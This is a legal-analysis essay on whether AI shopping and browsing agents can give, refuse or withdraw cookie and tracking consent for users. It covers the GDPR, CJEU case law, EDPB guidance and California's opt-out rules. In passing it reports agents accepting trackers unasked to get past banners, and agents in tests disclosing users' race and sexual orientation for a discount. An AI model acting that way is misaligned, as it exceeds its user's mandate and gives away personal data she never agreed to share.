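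The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has since produced a template for national laws, the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025). It proposes that a contract should not be invalid solely because no human reviewed what an automated system did. The parties can agree on whose act it was. Otherwise, Article 7 attributes the act to the person who used the system to perform it. The accompanying guide suggests considering who controlled the system's settings and who benefited from the act, among other circumstances.

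Under Article 7, the act remains the user's even if the outcome was unexpected. If Maria's agent ordered 400 pairs of shoes, the order would still be hers. Under an optional article, though, the shop couldn't rely on the order if she could not reasonably have expected it and the shop should have realised this.

European work has so far focused on contracts too. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, a joint project with UNCITRAL, offers clauses that companies can use while they wait for legislation. They suit businesses that trade regularly or share a platform, but Maria has no agreement with a shop she has never heard of.

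Rida relies on older rules. In most European civil law, a representative can bind the person they represent only within the authority granted. There is an exception for apparent authority, where the other side had good reason to believe the authority existed. A shop might invoke this exception if an order came through Maria's own customer account.

### Can the same rules produce consent?

These rules would let a court treat the click on "Accept all" as Maria's act. Data protection law also requires that the act express her wish and that she be informed, and attributing the click to her doesn't establish either. UNCITRAL's guide describes attribution as identifying the person behind a system's output, which is separate from determining the legal consequences. The drafters considered a rule on how to establish what a user intended or knew, but left that to judges. The model law applies only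 to contracts, although the guide suggests that its principles may be useful elsewhere.

The hardest requirement to carry over is that consent be informed. People are often bound by contracts they haven't read, and the US statute extends this to contracts nobody has read. UNCITRAL's attribution rule doesn't require the user to know about the individual steps her system takes. But under the GDPR, uninformed consent doesn't count as consent.

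Contract law also protects people who rely on an agreement. A shop that packs and posts the shoes needs to know that the order will stand. It has much less reason to rely on consent, because Maria can withdraw it at any time under Article 7(3) of the GDPR. This makes apparent authority a weak argument for tracking her. The shop may have believed that the agent could accept for her, but that belief doesn't amount to consent if she never wished to be tracked, and the shop has to prove that she consented.

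The right to withdraw makes delegation safer only for the future. Maria can reverse a bad answer, but the ICO points out that withdrawal doesn't affect the lawfulness of what the company has already done with the data. She also has to know about a consent before she can withdraw it.

The objection that data protection is a fundamental right seems weaker. People exercise fundamental rights through others when a lawyer speaks for them in court, and the Gießen custodian was allowed to consent for an adult in his or her care. But the right's status does justify caution about implied authority. If a user asks an agent to buy shoes, a court should not infer that the user also permitted it to give up part of a fundamental right.

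### Should an AI agent be allowed to decide?

People who study consent disagree about what it is for, which affects how much of it they would leave to software. *Do we have a shared understanding of consent?* (Chiang and Cobb, 2026) reports early results from interviews with experts. Some thought consent mattered because it respects autonomy, while another saw it mainly as a form of protection. If consent exists to protect people, another safeguard could replace it, but Chiang and Cobb infer that nothing could if it exists to respect autonomy, because the person has to make the choice herself. That may go too far, since a person can also exercise autonomy by choosing someone to decide for her.

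Vrecar argues in *Why AI Shouldn’t Decide What We Share with AI* that AI cannot consent for a user under Article 4(11) of the GDPR, because the consent would no longer be free, informed or an unambiguous indication of the user's wishes. He would let AI explain privacy policies, though he worries that it would make errors. His group instead tried a standard browser layout for cookie choices. Eight of the ten participants preferred it to ordinary banners, but all ten were men aged 18 to 30, so the result is only preliminary.

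Vrecar's reading of Article 4(11) is persuasive when the agent chooses the answer, but much less so when it only passes on Maria's decision, because the wishes are then hers. He doesn't distinguish between the two cases in his argument.

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) defend delegation more broadly in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, although they discuss access to websites, not consent. They argue that an authorised agent is a means of exercising the user's right, like her browser, and claims no right of its own. They compare the agent to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient, where refusing to deal with the surrogate would mean ignoring the patient's own authority.

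The medical comparison doesn't fit Maria well. Surrogates usually step in because the patient cannot decide, and they can discuss the treatment with a doctor. Maria can decide but has chosen to do something else. Pattison and colleagues also protect only what an agent does within the scope its user has authorised, which gives no support to an agent that accepts trackers to dismiss a banner.

In Rida's account, consent always comes from a person, and an agent can bind its user only within the mandate she gave it. If Maria gave her agent no mandate for trackers, its click does not bind her, which is sensible.

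However, a mandate normally goes to someone who can hold it, and Rida accepts that software has no legal personality. The same problem arises in US law, where the leading restatement of agency law requires an agent to be a person, according to *Delegating to Machines*, a set of slides by Mathews, Radke and colleagues (2026) for a conference of privacy professionals. Rida could reply that the mandate is just the instructions Maria gave. That works as long as her instructions settle the answer, but once the agent has to use its own judgement, the mandate needs a holder.

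The agent provider could be that holder, since a company has legal personality. Maria would then appoint a business to decide who may track her. Google, which makes Project Mariner, also sells advertising, so she might reasonably ask whose interests it would serve as her representative.

In *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, Freiberger (2026) proposes an agent that would answer routine consent banners by itself, using a profile of its user, and refer uncertain or risky ones to the user. He argues that the law should treat it as a decision-support tool, not as a legal proxy, because the user sets up the profile, reviews the important decisions and can check the rest afterwards.

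That description fits the banners the user reviews. On routine banners, the agent gives an answer she hasn't seen, so the agent has made the decision, even if this is called decision support. Checking later doesn't help, because the trackers have already been running. Freiberger's best defence is that the user decided when she set up the profile. This is convincing if she chose a rule such as accepting analytics on news sites, but less so if she answered general questions about her interest in privacy and the agent worked out the rest. Freiberger himself treats how far the GDPR allows automated consent as an open question.

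Mathews and colleagues, who are practising lawyers, are more cautious. In their slides, they list consent to advertising cookies and tracking, and to the use of sensitive data, under the heading "Non-delegable acts". But the list follows a question about whether some actions should always require a human, and they write on another slide that an AI's click on "I agree" is "not automatically invalid". They expect courts to ask whether the user intended the result, gave the agent authority and understood what she was agreeing to, and whether the website allowed delegation.

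On 9 March 2026, a US court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity's AI agents from password-protected parts of Amazon's site. The court held that a customer's permission was not enough without Amazon's. Perplexity appealed the next day. The case concerned computer access law, so it doesn't decide whether an agent can consent to cookies on a page open to everyone.

The list of non-delegable acts also includes forming a contract, which US law expressly allows electronic agents to do, so it is better read as a list of acts that legislators might reserve for humans than as a statement of current law. Reserving tracking consent for humans would also bring back the consent fatigue that makes delegation appealing. A ban would at least need to exempt agents acting as messengers, or it would stop an agent from clicking "Reject all" after Maria had read the banner and told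 it to.

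## Would an agent's click be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous?

Even if Maria is allowed to answer a banner through her agent, the answer has to meet the GDPR's four requirements. The GDPR's articles are binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) makes the final decision on what they mean. The recitals only help to interpret the articles. EDPB guidelines show how regulators are likely to apply the articles, but a court can disagree.

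Three CJEU judgments matter most here, and none involved an AI agent. In *Planet49* (2019), people entering an online lottery found a box already ticked that allowed cookies to follow them across advertisers' websites. In *Orange România* (2020), a phone company kept copies of its customers' identity documents. Its sales staff had ticked the consent box before the customers signed, and the company said the customers had agreed aloud. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the court considered whether Facebook's users could freely agree to Meta collecting data about their activity on other sites, given Facebook's dominance among social networks.

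### Freely given

Under recital 42, consent is not free if the person has no genuine choice or cannot refuse without detriment. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) add that consent is invalid if any inappropriate pressure or influence stops the person from exercising their free will.

The clearest example is the cookie wall, where a site hides its content and offers only an "Accept cookies" button. National authorities used to disagree about them. Santos and colleagues describe a 2018 decision in which Austria's authority allowed the newspaper *Der Standard* to offer full access with cookies, limited access without them, or a paid subscription. Spain's guidance let many sites turn away people who refused cookies, while the Dutch and Belgian authorities objected to this. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines rejected cookie walls.

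The strictest page in Ukani and colleagues' shoe test opened whether the visitor accepted or rejected cookies, so it was not a cookie wall in this sense. A person who accepted there would have had a free choice. Several agents also accepted, which raises the question of whether the choice must be free for the agent or for the user. The guidelines refer to pressure on the data subject, and a banner that only the agent sees puts no pressure on Maria. A shop could therefore argue that her consent was free.

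That argument is weak because the requirement is meant to ensure that consent comes from the person's own choice. GPT-4o accepted the newspaper site's dialog but not its footer because the dialog blocked the page, not because a user wanted it to.

Agents also give shops a new way to argue that consent was freely given. Maria's agent can compare a hundred shops in the time she takes to open one, so a shop that refuses to sell without advertising consent might say that the agent could have gone elsewhere. The EDPB rejects this argument. A company can offer a choice between two equivalent services of its own, one without the extra data use, but it can't rely on a competitor's service, which might change at any time.

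Consent may also not be free if a single request bundles several purposes. In the guidelines' example, a retailer asks customers in one request for consent to send them marketing emails and to share their details with other companies in its group. This consent is invalid because customers can't agree to one purpose and refuse the other. In *Meta*, the CJEU similarly said that Facebook's users should be able to consent separately to the use of data from outside Facebook. If they can't, courts must presume that their consent to that use is not free.

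If Maria's rule is "accept analytics, refuse advertising", her agent can't follow it on a banner with a single button for both. Accepting both would give the shop consent that is presumed invalid and that covers advertising, which she had ruled out.

The law on pay-or-consent offers is less settled. The CJEU said that Facebook's users must be able to refuse unnecessary data uses without giving up the service, and that Meta must offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". An EDPB opinion (2024) on such offers covers only those made by large online platforms. It concluded that most of them fail the requirement of free consent, according to *Explaining consented data* (Rijo, 2026).

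Talus (2023), the EDPB's chair, told the European Commission in *EDPB reply to the Commission's Initiative for a voluntary business pledge* that regulators must assess smaller sites case by case. One factor is whether the site also offers a version with less intrusive advertising, such as ads matched only to the page's content.

Suppose Maria's agent reaches a site like hoerzu.de, which charged €4 to opt out of tracking. Maria could decide whether avoiding the trackers was worth €4. An agent without permission to spend money can only accept tracking or leave. If it accepts, its click doesn't show which option Maria would have preferred, because the agent couldn't pay.

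Pressure can come from the agent provider too. A provider might offer its shopping feature only to users who let the agent accept cookies whenever that helps it finish a task. The wording of Article 7(4), which covers services made conditional on unnecessary consent, isn't limited to services from the company that wants the data. A regulator could therefore find that Maria's consent wasn't freely given, because of a condition the shop didn't set and couldn't see.

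### Specific

Article 6(1)(a) of the GDPR allows consent for "one or more specific purposes". In *Planet49*, the CJEU rejected the company's argument that people who pressed the button to enter a lottery had also agreed to its cookies. The court held that consent must relate to the particular data use in question and cannot be inferred from what the person wanted for some other purpose.

An agent's click therefore doesn't give valid consent to tracking if the user gave no instructions about it. Maria asked for shoes, and her request was no more a consent to trackers than the lottery entry was. The same reasoning applies when a company wants to use data for a new purpose. In an EDPB example, a cable network's subscribers agreed to film suggestions based on what they watched. If the network later wants to let other companies target advertising with the same data, it needs new consent.

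A specific instruction is easier to defend, because Maria has named a shop and a purpose. But it covers nothing else, and agents often change plans. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that gives a user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and moves on to another. If Maria's shop has sold out and the agent tries a second one, her instruction about the first shop's analytics doesn't extend to the second.

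A standing instruction can name purposes but not the shops that will later ask for consent. Recital 32 offers some support for treating such an instruction as consent, since it lists "choosing technical settings for information society services" (online services) among the ways to consent, and a setting in Maria's agent looks much like that. But the same sentence requires conduct that clearly shows that the person accepts the proposed data use, and the shop had not proposed anything to Maria when she set her rule.

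Choosing settings in advance may not by itself invalidate consent. In *Meta*, the CJEU also held that people can make sensitive data public through individual settings they chose beforehand "with full knowledge of the facts", according to the operative part of the judgment reproduced in *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023) by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The ruling concerns publication, not consent to tracking, but it shows that an earlier setting can express a later agreement. The obstacle for Maria is that she didn't know the facts about a shop she had never heard of.

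In a 2023 letter, Talus ruled out treating general browser settings that allow cookies as consent. She left open whether more detailed software settings could work, but said that consent given through them must be specific and informed for the context in which it applies. The EDPB had not yet assessed any tool detailed enough to make advance consent valid.

Maria's rule doesn't have to list every cookie. Santos and colleagues argue that a site needs consent for each purpose, not for each cookie or company, and Talus accepts that one yes can cover a well-described advertising purpose. That yes can include technical steps for that purpose, such as limiting how often someone sees an advertisement, but not a separate use such as collecting email addresses for marketing. A rule organised by purpose therefore has the right structure, though the agent may still have to guess what vague labels mean.

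Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen argue in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* that consent becomes "functionally obsolete" when nobody can determine an autonomous agent's intent in advance. This may be true of data that an agent collects and reuses for itself. It is less convincing for a cookie banner, because the shop sets the purposes and has to state them before it asks for consent. Maria can't predict which shops her agent will visit, but the agent could tell her when it reaches one.

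### Informed

Recital 42 requires the data subject to know at least the controller's identity and the purposes for using the data. The EDPB adds the type of data, the right to withdraw consent, any automated decisions, and any risks from sending the data to countries without adequate protection. In *Planet49*, the CJEU held that people must also be told how long the advertising cookies last and whether other companies can access them.

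Maria could know some of this when she sets a standing instruction:

| What she needs to know | Can a rule set in advance cover it? |
|---|---|
| Who the controller is | No, unless the rule names the shop |
| The purpose | Yes, if the shop's wording matches the rule |
| The type of data | Partly, if the rule lists the types she allows |
| Her right to withdraw | Yes, because it applies everywhere |
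| How long the cookies last | Yes, if the rule sets a maximum |
| Whether other companies can access them | Yes, if the rule excludes other companies |
| Automated decisions and risky transfers | Yes, if the rule excludes them |

A careful rule might read "let shops count my visits with cookies that last no more than a month and that no other company can read". Maria would know far more about what she was accepting than she would with "accept analytics", but she still wouldn't know who was asking for her consent.

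The agent would have the information in the banner, but whether that makes the consent informed depends on whose knowledge counts. In *Designing Compliant Agentic AI*, slides from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, Gausling and Joint say that consent through an agent is uninformed because agents may read cookie banners without understanding them. They also say that the German rule attributing a representative's knowledge to the person represented is unsuitable for probabilistic AI.

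Their first reason, the agent's limited understanding, is weaker than it looks. Current models probably understand a list of advertising purposes better than many shoppers do, and a better model would fix any remaining gap. But Maria would know no more about the shop even if her agent understood its banner perfectly.

A shop's best reply is that it informed Maria by informing her agent, just as a letter delivered to a company's post room reaches the company. In *Orange România*, the CJEU said a controller must provide clear information that lets people know the main facts and easily work out the consequences of consenting. A shop arguably meets this duty by displaying the information, even though Maria chose not to look at it.

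Recital 42 makes this hard to accept, since it is the data subject who should be aware of the controller and the purposes. Maria's position also differs from that of someone who ignores a banner's text. That person at least knows that a site has asked for something and can open the details, while Maria doesn't learn that there was a request. The stricter reading is therefore better, although none of the three judgments settles the point.

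An agent can still help to inform its user. The GDPR doesn't prescribe a format for the information, and the EDPB accepts written, spoken, audio and video information, as well as short notices with further detail behind them. Maria's agent could read the request aloud or summarise it before she answers. But if the summary left out an advertising partner or misstated a purpose, she would be uninformed even if the shop's banner was faultless. The shop would still have to prove valid consent, though it would have no way of knowing about the error.

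Maria's original banner, with its hundreds of partners, would probably fail even without an agent. The EDPB requires a consent request to name every other company that wants to rely on the consent. Talus says sites should name the companies that will actually receive the data, not a list of potential recipients. Talus also considers consent unlikely to be valid when a very large number of partners use data for a single purpose, so "Accept all" would be doubtful even if Maria had read every name.

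### Unambiguous

Consent requires a clear affirmative action, and the EDPB says scrolling isn't one. Other gestures can qualify, such as swiping a bar on a screen or waving at a smart camera, according to Inside Privacy's *Updated EDPB guidelines on consent and implications for cookies*. The EDPB says the site has to make clear what the gesture means, for example by asking people to swipe to agree to a particular use of particular information.

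Consent can therefore take different forms, but it matters who gives it. In *Orange România*, the CJEU held that only active behaviour by the data subject, intended to give consent, is relevant. The customers had apparently not ticked the box themselves, so the tick did not show that they agreed. Their signatures didn't prove it either without some sign that they had "read and digested" the clause.

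This ruling doesn't necessarily rule out every click by an agent. The sales staff in that case worked for the company that wanted the documents, whereas Maria's agent works for her. The CJEU objected that a tick made by the company's own staff was poor evidence of what the customers had said. It didn't reject spoken consent, which Recital 32 accepts, and it left the Romanian court to investigate what had happened.

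If Maria reads the banner and tells her agent to accept analytics, her statement can be the affirmative action, and the click only communicates it to the shop. A specific instruction given in advance can also be the affirmative action, although more time passes between it and the click.

With a standing instruction, Maria sets the rule before any shop has asked for her consent, and her agent later clicks in response to the shop's request. Her lawyer could argue that the rule and the click together form one affirmative action when the banner uses exactly the category in her rule. If the agent has to interpret the banner, the link between her rule and the click depends on the agent's judgement, and her agreement is no longer clear.

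Settings that the provider chose are less likely to amount to valid consent. A user who leaves Browser Use's cookie-accepting extension in place has done nothing to agree. This is close to a pre-ticked box, and Talus says that a default yes in software settings is not valid consent. An agent that says it will accept unless Maria objects has the same problem, because her silence would have to count as a yes.

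When the agent infers Maria's choice, she may not have acted at all. She might have switched on a feature that predicts her answers, but that shows only that she wanted predictions, not that she agreed to any shop's analytics.

### Maria's case under all four requirements

To test delegation separately from the faults of Maria's banner, suppose the shop improves the banner. The new one names the shop and one analytics company, asks separately about analytics and advertising, and makes refusing as easy as accepting. In each row below, the agent accepts analytics only. Verdicts marked "law" follow from the GDPR's text or a CJEU ruling, while those marked "argument" require extending the text or a ruling to agents.

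| How the agent comes to click | Freely given | Specific | Informed | Unambiguous | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relayed decision | Yes: she can refuse and still buy the shoes (law) | Yes: she answers this request for this purpose (law) | Yes, if she sees the request itself (law); probably, if she gets an accurate summary (argument) | Probably: her statement is the act and the click carries it (argument) | Probably valid |
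| Specific instruction | Probably: she was free to instruct the agent to refuse (argument) | Yes, but only for the shop and purpose she named (law) | Only if she had the shop's cookie information first (law) | Probably: her instruction is the act (argument) | Valid only if she was informed beforehand |
| Standing instruction | Probably, if she set the rule without pressure (argument) | Doubtful: she chose the purpose before any shop proposed it (argument) | Probably not: only the agent knows who is asking (argument) | Doubtful: her act came before the request (argument) | Probably invalid |
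| Inferred choice | No: the agent made the choice for her (argument) | No: her past answers concerned other sites' data use (law) | Probably not: only the agent saw the request (argument) | No: she did nothing to agree to this (law) | Invalid |
| Uninstructed click | No: she had no part in the choice (argument) | No: asking for shoes is not agreeing to analytics (law) | No: she never entrusted the request to the agent (law) | No: she did nothing to agree to this (law) | Invalid |

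Consent is invalid if it fails any one of the four requirements. The standing instruction is the most open to dispute, because its weakest points are all arguable. A court could uphold it for a narrow rule that matched the banner exactly, if the court took the post-room view of information and read recital 32 generously. An inferred choice would be harder to uphold on those grounds, because even a more accurate prediction of Maria's choice wouldn't be an act by Maria.

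A provider could strengthen a standing instruction by having the agent show Maria the shop's name and the relevant facts, then wait for her to confirm. This would turn the instruction into a relayed decision and interrupt her again, but confirming a short, consistent notice would take less effort than working through a new banner on every site.

### Explicit consent for sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits using certain sensitive data, including data about health, religion and sexual orientation. One exception is the person's explicit consent, which the EDPB says requires an express statement. Consent must also be explicit when a company relies on it for certain automated decisions or for sending data to countries without adequate safeguards.

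Ordinary shopping can involve sensitive data. Suppose Maria has diabetes and asks her agent to order special shoes from a medical supplier. In *Meta*, the CJEU considered a social network that collects data about people's visits to sensitive sites and what they enter there when ordering. According to FRA's text of the ruling, this counts as using sensitive data if it can reveal, for example, someone's health. An advertising tracker on the supplier's order page could also reveal information about Maria's health, so consent to it may have to be explicit.

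The EDPB's examples of explicit consent include filling in an online form, sending an email, uploading a signed document, and saying yes or pressing a button during a phone call. These used to be good evidence that a person was involved. An agent can now fill in the form, send the email and upload a stored scan of Maria's signature. The supplier would have what looked like an express statement from Maria, but she might not have made one.

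A relayed decision can still count as explicit consent if Maria makes the statement herself and the agent only delivers it. A specific instruction can also count if it expressly covers her health data and she had the necessary information. A general rule such as "accept analytics" doesn't mention health, so it would be hard to call it explicit consent to anything that reveals her diabetes. The agent's prediction of what Maria would choose is not a statement by her.

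Article 9 also protects details of race and sexual orientation, which two agents disclosed for a discount in tests by Ukani and colleagues. If the shop relied on consent, it would need an express statement from the user, and the agent typing her details into a form would not count as one.

Jenkins and colleagues suggest that highly sensitive decisions could require authentication instead of a simple yes or no. For example, Maria might have to use her fingerprint before the supplier could use her health data for advertising. That would make it much harder for an agent to answer alone. But a fingerprint shows only that she was present, so she would also need to see what she was approving.

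### What if people don't read the banners either?

One objection is that this holds agents to a standard that people don't meet. Rijo contrasts the 99.9 per cent consent that pay-or-consent sites record with a "real" rate of between 0.16 and 7 per cent. The lower figures depend on how one measures what people really want, but the gap is too large for measurement alone to explain. It seems odd to reject the click of an agent that has read all the terms if a person's hurried click can count without their reading any.

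Many hurried human clicks aren't valid consent either. If the banner hides the partners or bundles the purposes, the consent is invalid however carefully the person clicked. A high acceptance rate therefore doesn't measure how many people gave valid consent.

But the law does accept some clicks by people who haven't read the text. In *Planet49*, the CJEU objected to the pre-ticked box because a user might not have read the information beside it, or even noticed the box. People who tick an empty box may not have read the information either, yet the judgment treats ticking a box as a possible way to consent. The difference is that someone who ticks a box has noticed it, acted in response, and had the chance to read the information.

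Maria can change her mind later only if her agent tells her that the shop asked for consent and that it said yes for her. A person who presses "Accept all" after half a second already knows they were asked and said yes, even though they know hardly more about the shop's partners than Maria does.

The objection is stronger as a criticism of the law. An agent that reads every banner and applies a rule Maria thought about for ten minutes might follow her wishes more faithfully than she would at the end of a long day. That would be a good reason for legislators to recognise narrow standing instructions, but not uninstructed clicks, where the agent reads the banner, if at all, only to get past it.

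An agent's mistakes can also spread further than a person's. If Maria carelessly accepts one banner, one site and its partners get her data, but if she words a rule badly or her agent misunderstands it, the agent may give the same wrong answer to every shop it visits.

Researchers could test the case for changing the law by giving people full information and plenty of time to decide about a set of consent banners. They could then compare those decisions with the same people's everyday clicks and with their agents' answers. If the agents' answers matched the considered decisions more closely than the everyday clicks did, human clicking would be a poor benchmark for judging agents. Under the present rules, Maria would still need to know which shop was asking for her consent.

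## Is refusing for the user easier to justify than accepting?

If Maria's agent had clicked "Reject all" at the shoe shop instead of "Accept all", its choice would have been much easier to defend, even though it would have had no more information about her wishes. The GDPR's four requirements apply to consent, so a refusal doesn't have to meet them. Where the law requires consent, the shop may not track Maria until she gives it, so her legal position is the same whether the agent refuses, closes the banner or does nothing.

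A faulty refusal doesn't help the shop either. Suppose Maria's rule told the agent to accept analytics, but it refused by mistake. The shop can't argue that an invalid refusal counts as consent. It would still have to prove that she consented, and she didn't.

A wrong refusal is also easier to correct than a wrong acceptance. If the agent wrongly refuses, Maria can accept on her next visit, and the shop loses some statistics. If it wrongly accepts, the shop's partners may have her data before she finds out. An agent that knows nothing about its user's wishes should therefore refuse.

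This argument applies only to declining, and only where the law forbids a data use until someone agrees to it. An agent might also withdraw consent that Maria gave earlier or object to a data use that never needed her consent, and either act changes her legal position.

### Withdrawing consent

Suppose Maria allowed a newspaper last year to recommend articles based on what she reads, and her agent now switches that setting off. As Kancherla, Santos and colleagues explain in *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either* (2024), the newspaper must stop using the data and, if it has no other legal ground for keeping it, delete it even if nobody asks. The agent would have overruled a choice Maria made herself, and she would lose a year of reading history that consenting again wouldn't bring back.

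An agent should therefore have an instruction before it withdraws consent, though a general one such as "withdraw all my advertising consents" should be enough. The GDPR prescribes no form for withdrawal. The German parliament's research service accepts that people can exercise even a highly personal right through someone else, which suggests that they can also withdraw consent that way. If the agent itself accepted trackers without instructions, it can reasonably withdraw without asking, since the shop never had valid consent.

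A site can demand very little proof that Maria authorised the withdrawal. Article 7(3) requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it, which Kancherla and colleagues take to mean the same interface and no more steps. A site that accepted an anonymous click as consent can therefore hardly require proof of identity to withdraw it. Article 12(6) lets a company ask for identification if it has reasonable doubts about who is making a request, but only for requests under Articles 15 to 21, which don't cover withdrawal.

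The bigger obstacle may be technical, because sites usually store a visitor's cookie choice in the browser. An agent working in Maria's own browser can change that choice, but an agent using a separate browser on the provider's servers can't, unless the site links the choice to her account and the agent logs in to it.

### Objecting to uses that never needed consent

The shop may rely on legitimate interests to post Maria a catalogue or to screen her payment for fraud. Refusing consent doesn't stop these uses of her data, so she would have to object under Article 21.

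If Maria objects to direct marketing, she needs no reason and the company must stop. For other uses based on legitimate interests, she must give grounds relating to her particular situation, and the company may continue if it has compelling grounds that override hers. An agent could send the marketing objection to every shop under one standing instruction. It would struggle with objections to the other uses, because a template sent to a thousand sites doesn't describe anyone's particular situation. Objecting everywhere could also lead a shop to cancel Maria's order because it couldn't screen the payment.

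Article 21(5) of the GDPR lets people who use online services object to the processing of their data "by automated means using technical specifications". This is the regulation's clearest support for letting software answer on a user's behalf, and it has no equivalent for giving consent. But the right still belongs to the user, and the software is only her means of exercising it, so the provision fits an agent that follows her instructions better than one that guesses what she wants.

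The article doesn't name any technical specification. The consumer federation vzbv sued LinkedIn, and in 2023 the Berlin Regional Court treated Do Not Track, an older browser signal, as a valid way to object. It barred LinkedIn from telling users that it ignored the signal. Other courts don't have to follow that decision.

Article 12(6) applies to objections, so a company with reasonable doubts may ask who is objecting. Such doubts are hard to justify when the objection is to marketing and comes from Maria's own account, because an impostor would only stop her from receiving some catalogues.

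### Opting out in California

US privacy law often has the opposite default. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), a company may generally sell an adult's personal data, or share it for targeted advertising, until that person opts out. If Maria lived in California, an agent that closed the banner without answering would leave the shop free to sell her data.

Clicking "Reject all" might not be enough either. California's regulations don't accept a cookie banner by itself as a way to opt out of sale, because cookies concern the collection of data, not its sale. In November 2026, staff at the state's privacy regulator proposed to its board a requirement that companies using a banner for opt-outs explain how the choice about cookies relates to the choice about sale (Anderson and McCulloh, 2026, *Reducing Friction in the Exercise of Privacy Rights*).

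The CCPA lets a consumer authorise another person to opt out for her. A company counts as a person but software doesn't, so Maria's authorised agent would have to be the company that provides her AI agent. A business may reject the request if the provider can't produce her signed permission.

Businesses can demand only limited proof from consumers who opt out themselves. The vehicle maker Polaris sent people a verification email and warned that it would cancel their opt-out if they didn't reply within ten days. CalPrivacy found that every such demand broke the rules because the web form had already collected enough information (De La Torre, 2026, *CalPrivacy’s Polaris Enforcement*). Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker* reports that the regulator also settled in August 2026 with an Iowa data broker that had allegedly required unnecessary information from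 people opting out.

The right level of proof for authorised agents remains in dispute. Anderson and McCulloh received conflicting recommendations on how businesses should verify these agents' requests. They proposed banning several obstacles, including repeated CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep out bots) and duplicate forms. They would also ban businesses from blocking email or IP addresses unless certain conditions are met.

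Such obstacles already stop AI agents. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, tested an agent on data brokers' request forms, using a set of 456 websites. CAPTCHAs and unstable browser control reduced the number of forms it could work through. The forms were for requesting a copy of one's data, but opt-out forms can have the same barriers.

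### The opt-out signal

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is an opt-out signal that requires no forms. A browser sends the signal to every site it contacts, and California requires businesses that sell or share data to obey it.

Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), much of which restates existing rules, a business must apply the signal to the browser and any profile linked to it, and to the consumer herself if it knows who she is. The business may not require any further information. The settings or public disclosures for the software that sends the signal must make clear that the signal is meant to opt the consumer out.

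An agent provider could meet that condition without collecting a signed permission from each user. But the CCPA also requires the regulator to write specifications ensuring that a signal represents the consumer's intent and is free of defaults that presuppose that intent. So even in an opt-out system, a provider is safer if users turn the signal on themselves.

If Maria normally uses GPC but shops through one of the agents that Ukani and colleagues tested, the shop receives no signal. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's text, a shop that knows who she is can't treat the missing signal as permission to sell her data again, but a shop that doesn't recognise her has no earlier opt-out to apply.

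An agent can also undo the signal's effect. If Maria's account settings allow a shop to sell her data, the shop must obey the signal but may point out the conflict and ask for her consent. If she agrees, the shop may ignore the signal for as long as it knows who she is. An agent that clicks "Yes" to dismiss this question could cancel a refusal Maria deliberately set up. The regulations require real consent here, so her agent's click would raise the same problems as clicking "Accept all" does in Europe.

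On 4 December 2026, the regulator, now called CalPrivacy, began a formal process to revise these rules (CalPrivacy, 2026). The changes would recognise GPC by name and require businesses to honour signals before loading trackers used to sell or share data. The public can comment until 20 January 2027.

The California Opt Me Out Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires browsers to offer an opt-out signal setting that a reasonable person can easily find and configure, according to Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025). A browser company that provides the setting isn't liable if a website ignores the signal, as IAPP's *California governor signs new law requiring in-browser opt-out preference signal* explains.

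The Act may apply to some agents. It defines a browser broadly as software that consumers use to access websites, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *California Opt Me Out Act* (2025). Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, easily fits that definition. A service that runs a browser on its own servers is a harder case, because the consumer gives instructions and the software visits the sites. Where the Act applies, the provider must offer the setting but doesn't have to switch it on.

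Gilbert (2026), in *What to expect when you're expecting the Global Privacy Control*, counts 23 US states with comprehensive privacy laws, including California. More than half of them require or at least recommend that companies respect signals like the Global Privacy Control. European proposals would let a signal give consent as well as refuse it.

### Tools that refuse, hide or accept

Browser extensions were answering cookie banners long before AI agents. *The Internet with Privacy Policies* (Jha, Trevisan and colleagues, 2022) describes several. Ninja Cookie approves only the cookies a site needs to work. Consent-O-Matic and Autoconsent recognise common banner systems and follow a fixed list of steps for each, accepting or refusing according to the user's settings.

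The Consent-O-Matic extension carries out a standing instruction that the user has set. An instruction to refuse doesn't have to meet the requirements for consent, but an instruction to accept has the same weaknesses as a standing instruction to an AI agent, even though the extension makes no predictions.

Other extensions, such as "I don't care about cookies", try to hide the banner. Jha and colleagues found that the results were unpredictable, with some sites recording an acceptance and others a refusal. A hidden banner should count as no consent in the EU, but hiding it does not stop the sale of data in California. Jha and colleagues also built Priv-Accept, which accepts banners so that researchers can measure the tracking that follows. It searches buttons for words such as "accept" and gets past about 90 per cent of banners.

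The older refusal tools fail on banners their developers didn't anticipate. An AI agent can read an unfamiliar banner in any common language and look for a way to refuse. But it may misread a switch, as several models did in Ramesh and colleagues' tests. A sensible design might use the older tools' fixed steps on the banners they cover and a language model on the rest.

Refusing doesn't require an especially advanced model. According to Security Point Break's *The Cookie Popup Monster We Just Can’t Slay*, noyb's founder Max Schrems pointed out at a conference in Berlin that much of the tracking industry still uses standard, machine-readable purpose categories.

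### What refusing by default costs

Maria can lose features she wants when an agent refuses for her. If she wants a newspaper to recommend articles, an agent that refuses everything will prevent that. The GDPR protects her from being punished for refusing, but it can't preserve a feature that depends on the data she has withheld.

Refusing can also cost money. Singh and colleagues found that the Spanish newspaper *El Confidencial* charged €36 to opt out, compared with €4 at hoerzu.de. Maria might well prefer to accept the trackers for one article she needs, or to pay €36 for a newspaper she reads every day.

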